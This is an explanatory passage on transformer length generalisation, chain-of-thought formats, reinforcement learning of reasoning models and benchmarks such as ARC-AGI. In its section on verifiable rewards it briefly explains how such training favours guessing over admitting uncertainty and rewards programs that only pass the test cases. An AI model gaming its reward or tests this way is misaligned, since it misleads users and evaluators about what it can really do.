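Writing out the steps of a computation does not guarantee that a model stays correct on problems that need more steps than those in training. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, gave a transformer a list of 24 links between 24 points and asked whether two of the points lie on the same ring. The chain of thought follows the links from the first point and stops when it reaches the second or returns to the start. This always took 6 steps in training and 12 in the test, though the list was the same length. The model soon solved every training problem but failed on the test problems.

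Each step only requires looking up one link, which the model had learned to do. But the rule "stop after six steps" fits the training traces just as well as "stop when you arrive", and Abbe and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the number of steps.

Training on short texts never adjusts the learned position vectors for later positions. Starting each training example at a random position solves this by giving every vector some training. A harder problem is that a method of finding things in the text may work only when the text is short. For example, there are only 16 strings of four bits, so any trace of 20 bits repeats at least one of them. A head that looks for the previous occurrence of the last four bits, as an induction head does with single tokens, may then copy from the wrong place.

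### The shortest program that fits

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, 2023) proposed a rule for predicting which tasks transformers can still solve when inputs are longer than those in training. It builds on RASP, a programming language that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to match the operations of transformer layers. RASP programs have no loops. Zhou and colleagues' version, RASP-L, also forbids most arithmetic on positions, so a program can refer to the next or previous position but cannot calculate the middle position of the input.

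According to the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. If that program is correct at every length, the trained model should be too. This is a simplicity bias in which simplicity is measured by program length in a language made for transformers. The conjecture can therefore predict which tasks a model will generalize to longer inputs, even when all of them have short programs in an ordinary programming language.

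One test was counting, in which a model given 2 and 5 must write 2, 3, 4, 5. Models trained on sequences of up to 60 tokens were nearly perfect on sequences of 150. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalise at all, presumably because a shortcut then fitted the data. Models also generalised to longer inputs when sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying a string without repeated symbols. They did not when copying strings made up of only two distinct symbols, and on parity and addition they were no better than chance once the input was five tokens longer than in training.

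The conjecture also suggested how to fix the failures. For addition, Zhou and colleagues put a letter before each digit and had the model write the answer backwards, so that 54 + 37 became a5 b4 + a3 b7, with the answer b1 a9. The letters let the model match digits without doing arithmetic on their positions, and the reversed order makes each carry depend on what the model has just written. Most models trained on more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole number. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol, however, a natural-looking chain of thought made the models worse, because producing it takes a more complicated program than doing the task directly.

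### C-RASP and an idealised learner

The conjecture was stated without a proof, and the programming language it refers to was not defined precisely enough to prove that a task has no program in it. *C-RASP*, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, is defined precisely enough for such proofs. A C-RASP program can test which symbol is at a position, count the earlier positions that have some property, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with AND and NOT. Its output is the value of its last line at the last position.

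Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, give a five-line program that decides whether a string contains "ab". On the string "baab" it runs like this:

| Line | b | a | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the a's exactly one place back | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Is line 1 at least 1? | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3. Is this symbol b, and is line 2 "yes"? | no | no | no | yes |
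| 4. Count the positions so far where line 3 is "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Is line 4 at least 1? | no | no | no | yes |

Huang and colleagues let a program look back a fixed distance, as line 1 does, and use a repeating pattern of positions, such as whether a position is odd or even. With this positional information, C-RASP can decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s and whether brackets of one type balance.

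They prove that some other tasks, including parity, adding numbers of any length and copying arbitrary strings, have no C-RASP program. Copying fails because nearly all the program's information about the earlier text comes from its counts. If it keeps ten counts over a 1,000-bit text, each count takes about 10 bits, so the program has only about 100 bits of information about the text.

To connect such programs with training, Huang and colleagues define an idealised learner. For each window size $n$, it picks a transformer that agrees with the target on every input up to length $n/2$ and whose complexity is within $1/n$ of the lowest possible among such transformers. The complexity measure adds up the number of layers and heads, the digits of precision, the size of the weights, and the attention that depends on position alone. If the target has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is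 correct on all inputs up to length $n$ once $n$ is large enough, which is twice the maximum length used to fit it.

The proof uses a limit on complexity, which leaves only finitely many different algorithms, even though infinitely many transformers implement them. Each wrong algorithm first fails at some input length. Once the training inputs are longer than the largest of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

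The theorem does not specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable function gives a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs in general. For a smaller class of programs, which matches transformers with fixed precision, an exponential bound on this length holds. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) derives the first bounds on the number of examples a transformer needs to learn a C-RASP program, but reports no experiments.

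The learner is also very different from a model trained in practice. It has access to every input up to length $n/2$, fits them all perfectly and does not use gradient descent. It multiplies all attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which keeps attention concentrated, so the dilution bound of Qiao and colleagues does not apply. The theorem covers only models with absolute positional encodings or no positional encodings.

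Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on 17 regular languages with inputs up to length 50, chose their settings by performance up to length 100, and tested on lengths 101 to 150. As predicted, the models generalised on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the four that provably have none. Membership in a circuit class could not have predicted this split, since all 17 languages lie in TC0.

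### Universal chains with a special encoding

None of these results allows the model to write intermediate steps. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) adds a chain of thought by letting a C-RASP program choose each next token. Earlier simulations use attention to find the tape head, which is awkward with softmax, so the paper simulates a *counter machine* instead. A counter machine has a finite set of rules and a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero, and it can compute everything a Turing machine can. Its counters are easy to read off a chain of thought, because a counter's value is the number of tokens that raise it minus the number that lower it.

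The machine checks parity by subtracting 2 from the number of a's until nothing is left. With four a's, the chain is "subtract 2", "subtract 2", "accept". Before each token, the program computes 4 minus twice the number of "subtract 2" tokens so far, which gives 4, 2 and 0. With five a's, it gets 5, 3, 1 and −1. It never reaches zero, so the machine rejects the input.

This method computes every computable property of a string that does not depend on the order of its symbols. It can fail when order matters. Jiang and colleagues prove that it cannot recognise palindromes, again because a few counts contain too little information. They get around this by adding a relative positional encoding, a fixed table of which positions each position can pick out. The table is the same for every task.

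For example, the input "abaa" has an a at positions 1, 3 and 4, which can be written as the binary string 1011. The model writes filler tokens until the whole text is 43 tokens long. In binary, 43 is 101011, and the digits after the first 0 are 1011, so position 43 encodes positions 1, 3 and 4. The program finds that these are exactly the positions of the a's and stops writing filler. The counter machine can then use 43 in its calculations as a record of where the a's are.

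The text must grow to at least $2^{m+1}$ tokens for an input of $m$ symbols, so a 50-symbol input needs more than two quadrillion tokens. The theorem therefore shows that softmax attention is no obstacle in principle, but it gives no practical way to reason.

Jiang and colleagues also trained small models on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognising primes, at lengths up to 100 and tested them at lengths up to 300. On numbers written as rows of identical symbols, the models were at least 99.7% accurate without any positional encoding. On binary numbers, models with the special encoding were 100% accurate, while models without it were 64% to 95% accurate at the training lengths and at most 0.4% accurate at longer ones.

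### A ceiling for ordinary encodings

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asked what a chain of thought can do without a special encoding. They proved that a C-RASP program with a finite vocabulary and only the two kinds of positional information that Huang and colleagues allow can decide only problems in TC0, however long its chain of thought.

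The proof divides the text into the input and everything the model writes after it. Suppose the program keeps ten counts and the input has a million symbols. Each count takes about 20 bits, so about 200 bits describe all that the program can use from the input, apart from a few counts near the input's end. These bits determine the whole chain of thought and the answer. A circuit can compute the counts with majority gates and look up the answer in a table with one row for each combination of counts. For an input of length $n$, the table has at most about $n^{10}$ rows, which is polynomial in $n$.

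Jiang and colleagues' universal chains for inputs in one symbol are compatible with the TC0 ceiling in Kraus and colleagues' theorem. The theorem uses the version of TC0 in which no simple procedure has to generate the circuits. A one-symbol alphabet has only one input of each length, so the circuit for that length can store the answer, even if finding it took a very long computation. The ceiling therefore limits how much a chain can use the order of its input, not how long it can calculate.

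The next table lists the assumptions of the universality and ceiling results. All three results assume the idealised learner, softmax attention and a chain of thought.

| | Jiang and colleagues, universal | Kraus and colleagues, ceiling | Kraus and colleagues, universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Finite | Finite | Grows with the problem |
| Positional encoding | Special relative encoding | Absolute or none | Absolute or none |
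| Chain length | At least exponential in the input | Any | Proportional to the machine's steps plus the input |
| What the learner can be sure to learn | Everything computable | Only problems in TC0 | Everything computable |

The TC0 ceiling is not tight, since palindromes lie in TC0 but have no C-RASP chain. For a problem outside TC0, Kraus and colleagues prove only that the learner keeps failing for *some* choice of how much longer the test problems are than the training problems, which does not rule out success at twice the training length. Composing permutations of five objects and evaluating Boolean formulas are outside TC0 only if TC0 differs from NC1.

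Most current models use rotary encodings. Kraus and colleagues expect the ceiling to apply to these and to ALiBi, because a 2025 paper by Yang and others translates transformers with these encodings into C-RASP. However, *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), which supplies part of their framework, describes extending the theory to rotary encodings as a next step.

### Signposts and recorded changes

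Two operations make it hard for a general chain of thought to carry over to longer problems: copying and finding the latest value. Copying is hard because a long string repeats itself, and a lookup by content can no longer tell the repeats apart. Finding the latest value is hard when a model relies on counts. If a program sets x to 9, then to 0 and then to 9 again, the model can tell from counts that x was 9 twice and 0 once, but not which value came last. Huang and colleagues' models failed on four regular languages. One of these is a minimal version of the latest-value problem, in which the model must decide whether the last symbol other than e is a b.

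For copying, Kraus and colleagues give every tape cell a *signpost*, a token that no other cell has. The input 011 becomes 0 c1 1 c2 1 c3. A head looking for cell 3 can match the token c3 directly, whatever symbols surround it. The model obtains the next signpost by going one up or down from the last, or by repeating it. For finding the latest value, the chain records changes instead of values. Let $I_\tau$ be 1 if a cell started with the symbol $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and let $N_{\sigma\to\tau}$ be the number of recorded changes from $\sigma$ to $\tau$ in that cell. Then

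$$B_\tau = I_\tau+\sum_{\sigma\ne\tau}N_{\sigma\to\tau}-\sum_{\sigma\ne\tau}N_{\tau\to\sigma}$$

equals 1 for the symbol now in the cell and 0 for every other. It depends only on counts, so the order of the changes does not matter.

The machine that adds 1 twice to 011 illustrates both remedies. Each step takes four tokens: the state, the signpost, a separator and the change.

| Step | State | Signpost | $B_0$ | $B_1$ | Change written |
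|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first addition | c3 | 0 | 1 | 1→0 |
| 2 | first addition | c2 | 0 | 1 | 1→0 |
| 3 | first addition | c1 | 1 | 0 | 0→1 |
| 4 | return | c2 | 1 | 0 | keep |
| 5 | second addition | c3 | 1 | 0 | 0→1 |

Cell 3 started with a 1 and, by step 5, has one recorded change from 1 to 0. The balance is therefore $1-1=0$ for the symbol 1 and $0+1=1$ for the symbol 0, so the machine correctly reads a 0. The standard simulation has to find the most recent visit to cell 3, whereas this one adds up the changes from every visit.

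Kraus and colleagues prove that a chain of thought with signposts can simulate any Turing machine, and that the idealised learner learns to continue it correctly on longer problems. Simulating a million steps of a one-tape machine takes four million tokens, plus at most about two million to write out the result.

This method requires a vocabulary that grows with the problem. But a real model has a fixed window, and a window of $N$ tokens needs only about $N/2$ signposts. The model must still train on all of them, so each short training example starts at a random signpost, just as it starts at a random position.

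### Tests on small models

Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million weights and absolute positional encodings on problems of length up to 30 or 50, then tested them on problems up to twice as long. The comparison models wrote an ordinary chain of thought without the remedies.

For parity, the ordinary chain lists the running parities, which for 0010100 are E E O O E E E (E for even, O for odd). The value-change chain writes a new letter only when the result changes, which gives E O E. A C-RASP program can produce this chain without locating any particular bit, by alternating E and O until there is one more letter than there are 1s in the input. Models trained on this format worked well at twice the training length, while models trained on the ordinary chain failed.

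The ordinary chain of thought failed on parity because its format needs lookups by position, which C-RASP does not allow. The TC0 limit was not the cause, since parity lies in TC0.

Signposts clearly improved accuracy on Boolean formulas longer than those in training. For permutations of five objects, models trained with signposts on up to 30 swaps generalised to about 50 swaps, 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved the results further. When training went up to 50 swaps, the permutation results were much weaker, and only one run with both methods generalised. Kraus and colleagues suspect that these models needed more training.

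They also looked at the first mistake in each chain on an easier version with two kinds of object. Signposts greatly reduced copying errors. As the theory predicts, most of the remaining errors at longer lengths were wrong updates of the arrangement, and these stayed rare only when the chain recorded changes.

The published curves look better than a typical run would. For each format, the researchers tried seven random starts with three training settings and reported the best three, chosen partly for accuracy on problems longer than those in training. The permutation models also needed extra help, such as a larger penalty for errors on signposts. Kraus and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Yu Huang and others for a guarantee about ordinary gradient descent. That proof covers permutation tracking and also requires a growing supply of identifiers.

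### Prompting existing models

To test whether the remedies help without new training, Kraus and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 7B, three open models from 2024 and early 2025. Ordinary numbers served as signposts, and each prompt contained five worked examples. On Boolean formulas and permutations of length 10 to 30, signposts generally improved accuracy, especially on longer problems. Without them, the models sometimes did worse than guessing because they stopped following the required format.

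In a second test, the models read a short program that repeatedly assigned constants to variables, and they had to give the final values without writing out any steps. All three models did much better when comments in the code recorded each change, such as "node_b: 1 -> 0".

Part of the gain comes from annotations that supply information the model would otherwise have to work out. The signposts in a Boolean formula list its parts in evaluation order and point to the operands of each operation, so the model doesn't have to infer these from the brackets. Similarly, someone must track a variable to write a comment giving its old value. The tests are good evidence that format matters to trained models, but weaker evidence that the models could use these formats on their own when a problem isn't annotated.

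### Copying the whole tape or hiding the past

Other researchers have found different ways round the same two obstacles. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, have the model rewrite the whole tape at every step with a small edit. In their format, the chain for 276 + 58 is

276+58 | 27g+5i(1,4) | 2h+f(1,34) | c+^(0,334) | 334.

Letters stand for the digits in use, with g for 6 and i for 8, and the caret marks a number with no digits left. The brackets hold the carry and the result so far. The first contains a carry of 1 and the digit 4, since 6 + 8 = 14. The previous copy always has the latest value, so the model never has to search further back.

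The method therefore depends on copying. Hou and colleagues use a positional encoding called Hard-ALiBi, in which some heads can attend only to the last few tokens and the others have no positional information. A head of the first kind can identify the last few symbols, and one of the second kind can then find the same sequence in the previous copy. They prove that such a RASP program can simulate a Turing machine, provided that no sequence of $n$ symbols, for a chosen $n$, occurs twice in the input or in what the machine generates. Kraus and colleagues object that this condition rules out full Turing-completeness. For example, the number 1000000 violates it for $n = 3$ because the sequence 000 occurs more than once.

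The models had 150 million weights and trained on numbers of up to 50 digits. Hou and colleagues also tested the models on single steps of ten randomly generated Turing machines. The models were almost perfect on tapes two to three times as long as those in training, but Hou and colleagues point out that errors could still accumulate over many steps. Some of the other results varied considerably between random starts. The chain of thought for adding two 100-digit numbers takes about 15,000 digits of text, although the model needs only the last 500 tokens at any time.

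Abbe and colleagues instead use an *inductive scratchpad*, in which the model computes each state from only the question and the previous state. The software masks all earlier states and renumbers the positions, so that every step looks like the first. The model then has no information about how many steps it has taken, so it cannot learn to stop after six. With this format, the model that had failed on 12-step walks could complete them after training on 6-step walks. The method suits tasks with a small state, because the model must rewrite the whole state at each step.

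The next table collects the results. The model sizes, input formats and standards of success differ, so it does not rank the methods.

| Format | Task | Longest in training | Result on longer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Program, Hou and colleagues | Addition | 50 digits | 98% at 100 digits |
| Turing Program | Multiplication by a 3-digit number | 50 digits | 97% at 100 digits |
| Turing Program | Gradient descent on a list of examples | 50 examples | 95% at 80 examples |
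| Inductive scratchpad, Abbe and colleagues | Parity | 30 bits | Generalises to 50–55 bits |
| Inductive scratchpad, random spaces in the input | Addition | 10 digits | Generalises to 18 digits |
| Inductive scratchpad, random tokens in the input | Addition | 4 digits | Generalises to 26 digits |
| Value changes, Kraus and colleagues | Parity | 30 or 50 bits | Generalises to twice the length |
| Signposts, Kraus and colleagues | Permutations of five objects | 30 swaps | Generalises to 1.7 times the length |

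In all these experiments, the researchers knew the algorithm and wrote the training chains to match it. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that value changes can be hard to define for real-world problems, where the corresponding Turing machine is not obvious.

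## Reasoning modes on new tasks

Developers of reasoning modes rarely know the best chain of thought for a problem, so they cannot write the training chains themselves. They check the final answer and let the model find its own chain of thought.

### Training on answers a computer can check

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of this method in January 2025. It took a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and trained it further by *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs more probable if they earn a reward. The problems came mostly from mathematics and programming, and a program checked the model's final answer against the known one or ran its code against tests. DeepSeek gave this model, R1-Zero, no worked solutions.

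The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same problem. If answer $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its score is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suppose one of four answers is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, which gives the right answer a score of $+1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.58$. Training then makes every token in the right chain more probable, including any pointless detours, and every token in the wrong chains less probable, including any sound steps. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. It therefore learns from problems that it solves some of the time.

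During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. Its chains of thought grew to thousands of tokens, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Chains in which the model checked its work or tried a second approach reached the right answer more often, so training made both habits more common. The chains also mixed languages and were hard to read, but this did not lower the reward, which depended on the answer.

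The same reward leads to other habits. A wrong guess and "I don't know" both get zero reward, so training favors guessing. A program that handles only the test cases gets the same reward as a correct one. Unless the developer penalizes length, the reward also doesn't encourage a model to stop early. In December 2024, Xingyu Chen and colleagues at Tencent asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, for the sum of 2 and 3. The model wrote about 900 tokens and solved the problem 13 times.

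The method does not always produce long chains of thought. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-weight model that had no reasoning mode, on tasks ranging from parity to competition mathematics and general knowledge. Its chains were about 1,000 characters long, compared with more than 10,000 for Alibaba's Qwen3. Its overall accuracy was comparable, and it did better on three artificial tasks that require many steps. However, it had been trained on the kinds of task in the test, an advantage that a general-purpose model cannot count on.

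Developers now usually let the user choose how much a model reasons. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, to write longer chains of thought as the instruction goes from "low" to "medium" to "high". Qwen3 has a switch that turns the chain off, and a token budget after which the software ends the chain and makes the model answer. DeepSeek shows users the full chain, while OpenAI hides the chains of its commercial models and shows at most a summary.

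### Does the training add ability?

In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has. They gave each model $k$ attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@$k$. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given tens or hundreds.

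An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a base model solves each of ten problems with probability 2% per attempt, while the trained model always solves seven of them and never the other three. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 70% and the base model 2% on average. With 256 attempts, the base model solves each problem with probability $1-0.98^{256}\approx99.4\%$, while the trained model still scores 70% because training has left it unable to solve the other three.

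Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected in June 2025 that pass@$k$ counts lucky guesses. The objection has some force because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses per problem would solve about 23% of the problems. When Wen and colleagues required correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, the trained models generally stayed ahead at every $k$. Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky guesses by reading the chains for some of the hardest questions, and they found at least one sound chain for most of them.

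Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia suspected that the earlier training runs had been too short. In May 2025 they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer and on more varied tasks. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that its base model could not solve in any number of attempts.

The dispute is partly about what it means for a base model to "have" an ability. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so strictly speaking, every base model can already produce every chain. But if a solution takes 100 decisions and the base model makes each one correctly half the time, the solution appears on average once in $2^{100}$ attempts. GRPO can only reinforce chains that it samples, which favours the view of Yue and colleagues for short training runs. Each update also changes which chains are likely to be sampled next, so longer training can reach solutions that the base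 model would almost never produce. The base model thus acts as an inductive bias for reinforcement learning, and the bias weakens as training continues.

Reasoning models have since solved open problems. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old question about graphs. The base model cannot have learned that proof from its training text. It is still unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed, because OpenAI has not published what the base model achieves with many attempts.

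### Where extra reasoning helps

In 2024 Zayne Sprague and colleagues combined the results of more than 100 papers on chain of thought and ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 data sets. In the papers, chain of thought raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic, but by only 0.7 on other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the answer.

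Those results mostly come from ordinary models prompted to write a chain of thought. In tests from 2026, a single reasoning model runs at several effort levels, so the weights stay the same and only the amount of reasoning changes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 short questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The strictest measure is the probability that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. A model that is right 97.8% of the time would pass a family only 70% of the time if its errors were independent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has that accuracy but passes 92.4% of the time, because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong.

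The next table gives the share of families passed by six of the models. The last column gives the average number of reasoning tokens at each setting. The companies count tokens differently, so their token counts can be compared safely only within a row.

| Model | Low effort | Highest effort | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% | 92.4% | 14 → 204 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.9% | 83.4% | 65 → 382 |
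| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1% | 80.5% | 29 → 6,616 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8% | 85.8% | 787 → 9,852 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3% | 67.6% | 32 → 6,340 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.1% | 63.0% | 252 → 5,162 |

"Low effort" evidently means different things for different models. Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Opus 5.5 already write hundreds of tokens at the low setting and gain almost nothing from writing more. The models that gain most write only a sentence or so at that setting. The pattern is rough, since Gemini 3.8 Flash gains 17 points when it goes from 861 tokens to 8,150. With reasoning switched off, an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, passes only 8.0% of the families. Low effort raises this to 36.6% and high effort to 44.7%, so the first thousand tokens bring most of the benefit.

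The gain also depends heavily on the subject. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort, its score fell 42.4 points on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, from 97.5% to 55.1%, but only 3.1 points on questions about pictures, from 69.9% to 66.8%. This fits the meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues well, although the models are two years newer and were trained to reason. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Kelly and colleagues conclude that reliable models need better perception as well as more reasoning.

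A likely explanation is that a chain of thought can only work on what the network has extracted from its input. Writing down a partial sum preserves it for the next step, but if the network's vectors for a picture do not distinguish two overlapping keys on a ring, writing more tokens about the picture cannot distinguish them.

Some of the errors come from a bias towards familiar problems. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the changed detail. Training on many copies of the original puzzle favours the usual answer, and a single altered word has to outweigh that training.

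The scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People answered 91% of the original questions in the final set correctly, usually in about a minute. They tended to do worst on the kinds of question that models did best on.

### How far ahead a model plans

If a model's answer were already fixed before it started writing, its chain of thought would not contribute to the answer. Xu and colleagues tested for this with a *probe*, a small network trained to predict something later, such as the final answer, from the hidden vector at one token of the chain.

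On parity, the probe could not predict the answer until the model had finished counting. In the 7-billion-weight model, its accuracy after each of the last four digits was 49%, 51%, 51% and 97%, where guessing gives 50%. With one digit left to count, the chain already contained the count so far and the last digit was in the question, so a single forward pass had the information to work out the answer one step early, but the probe found no sign of it. Qwen3 with 32 billion weights gave similar results. On the task of deciding whether two points lie on the same ring, the probe could read the answer only after the chain had traced a complete path or ring.

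On general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer fairly well within the first few tokens. These early predictions were less accurate than the same model's answers when it had to reply at once, so they look more like a first guess than the result of hidden reasoning. When the probe was very confident after five tokens, Xu and colleagues stopped the chain and made the model answer directly. This cut Qwen3's reasoning short on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and none of the parity problems, and its average accuracy over all 12 tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

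When a probe finds nothing, that is usually weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form the probe cannot decode. That explanation is less likely here because the same probe decoded the answer almost perfectly once the model had counted the last digit. The result does not extend to all kinds of planning. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhyme words before it began the second line of a rhyming couplet. Choosing a word that fits is a lookup, which is much easier for attention than computing parity.

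### Long exact execution

A model that works one step at a time must get every step right, and the *Tower of Hanoi* puzzle tests whether it can. A stack of disks starts on one of three pegs, and the player must move it to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The rule for choosing each move is simple and never changes.

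In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well with far fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large ones, both failed completely, by ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Beyond a certain size, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help, so the difficulty was in carrying it out.

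Alex Lawsen replied within days that the results partly reflected how long the answers had to be. A model had to list every move, and some models wrote that they were stopping to save space. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, models could write it. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet models were marked as failing them.

The second objection is correct, but the first is only part of the explanation. At roughly ten tokens per move, the list of moves for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, below the 64,000 that Apple allowed. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests and let models give the solution in stages. The models still failed at around eight disks, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers once the researchers had removed the impossible cases. The number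 of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant built a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no reasoning mode. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move. For each move, the software kept calling the model until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, discarding replies that were too long or badly formatted.

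Voting works because it reduces errors exponentially. Suppose that a single reply is wrong 0.2% of the time, about the rate that Meyerson and colleagues measured, and take the worst case in which all wrong replies agree. If errors are independent, the chance that the wrong answer gets three votes ahead first is about

$$\left(\frac{0.002}{0.998}\right)^3\approx 8\times10^{-9}$$

per move, or less than 1% over the whole run. Without voting, the system would make about 2,100 mistakes. With a lead of two votes it would make about four.

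The result shows that language models can carry out a million exact steps, although the researchers supplied the strategy and the software divided up the work. It also suggests why a single long chain is fragile. The model has to find the current position among thousands of earlier ones. Abbe and colleagues removed this obstacle by hiding all earlier states.

### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

In mathematics and programming, a model can draw on a lot of similar training material. The ARC-AGI tests aim to remove that advantage by giving each puzzle its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples. François Chollet, the computer scientist who devised the first test in 2019, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three versions.

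Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 gives example pairs of coloured grids, at most 30 by 30 cells, that show a grid before and after some change. The solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles use only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and counting. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules.

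ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. If a person needs $h$ actions for a level and the AI system needs $a$, the system scores $(h/a)^2$ on that level, up to a cap. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

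The foundation reports that humans can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of ten testers completed each game on the first attempt. But OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly before reasoning modes, from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize later disclosed that OpenAI had trained this preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, so such puzzles were not entirely new to it.

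The next table gives scores on the two later tests. The first score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the second from the ARC Prize review of 2025, and most of the others from ARC Prize's *Results*. The 70.3% is an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026 in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – |
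| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 may have risen partly because models were familiar with the format. The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers, referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. A developer could generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, check the solutions by computer and train on the successful chains of thought. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether on purpose or not. If so, the models had trained on the same type of puzzle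 as the private ones, though not on the private puzzles themselves.

ARC-AGI-3 guards against this better, because its private games are deliberately different from the public ones. The foundation argued in the same paper that reasoning models work only where the base model has enough knowledge and a computer can check the answers, so their reasoning stays tied to the subjects they were trained on. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on private games with unknown rules, which weakens that argument considerably. Developers might have trained on imitations of the games, though no published evidence shows that OpenAI did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

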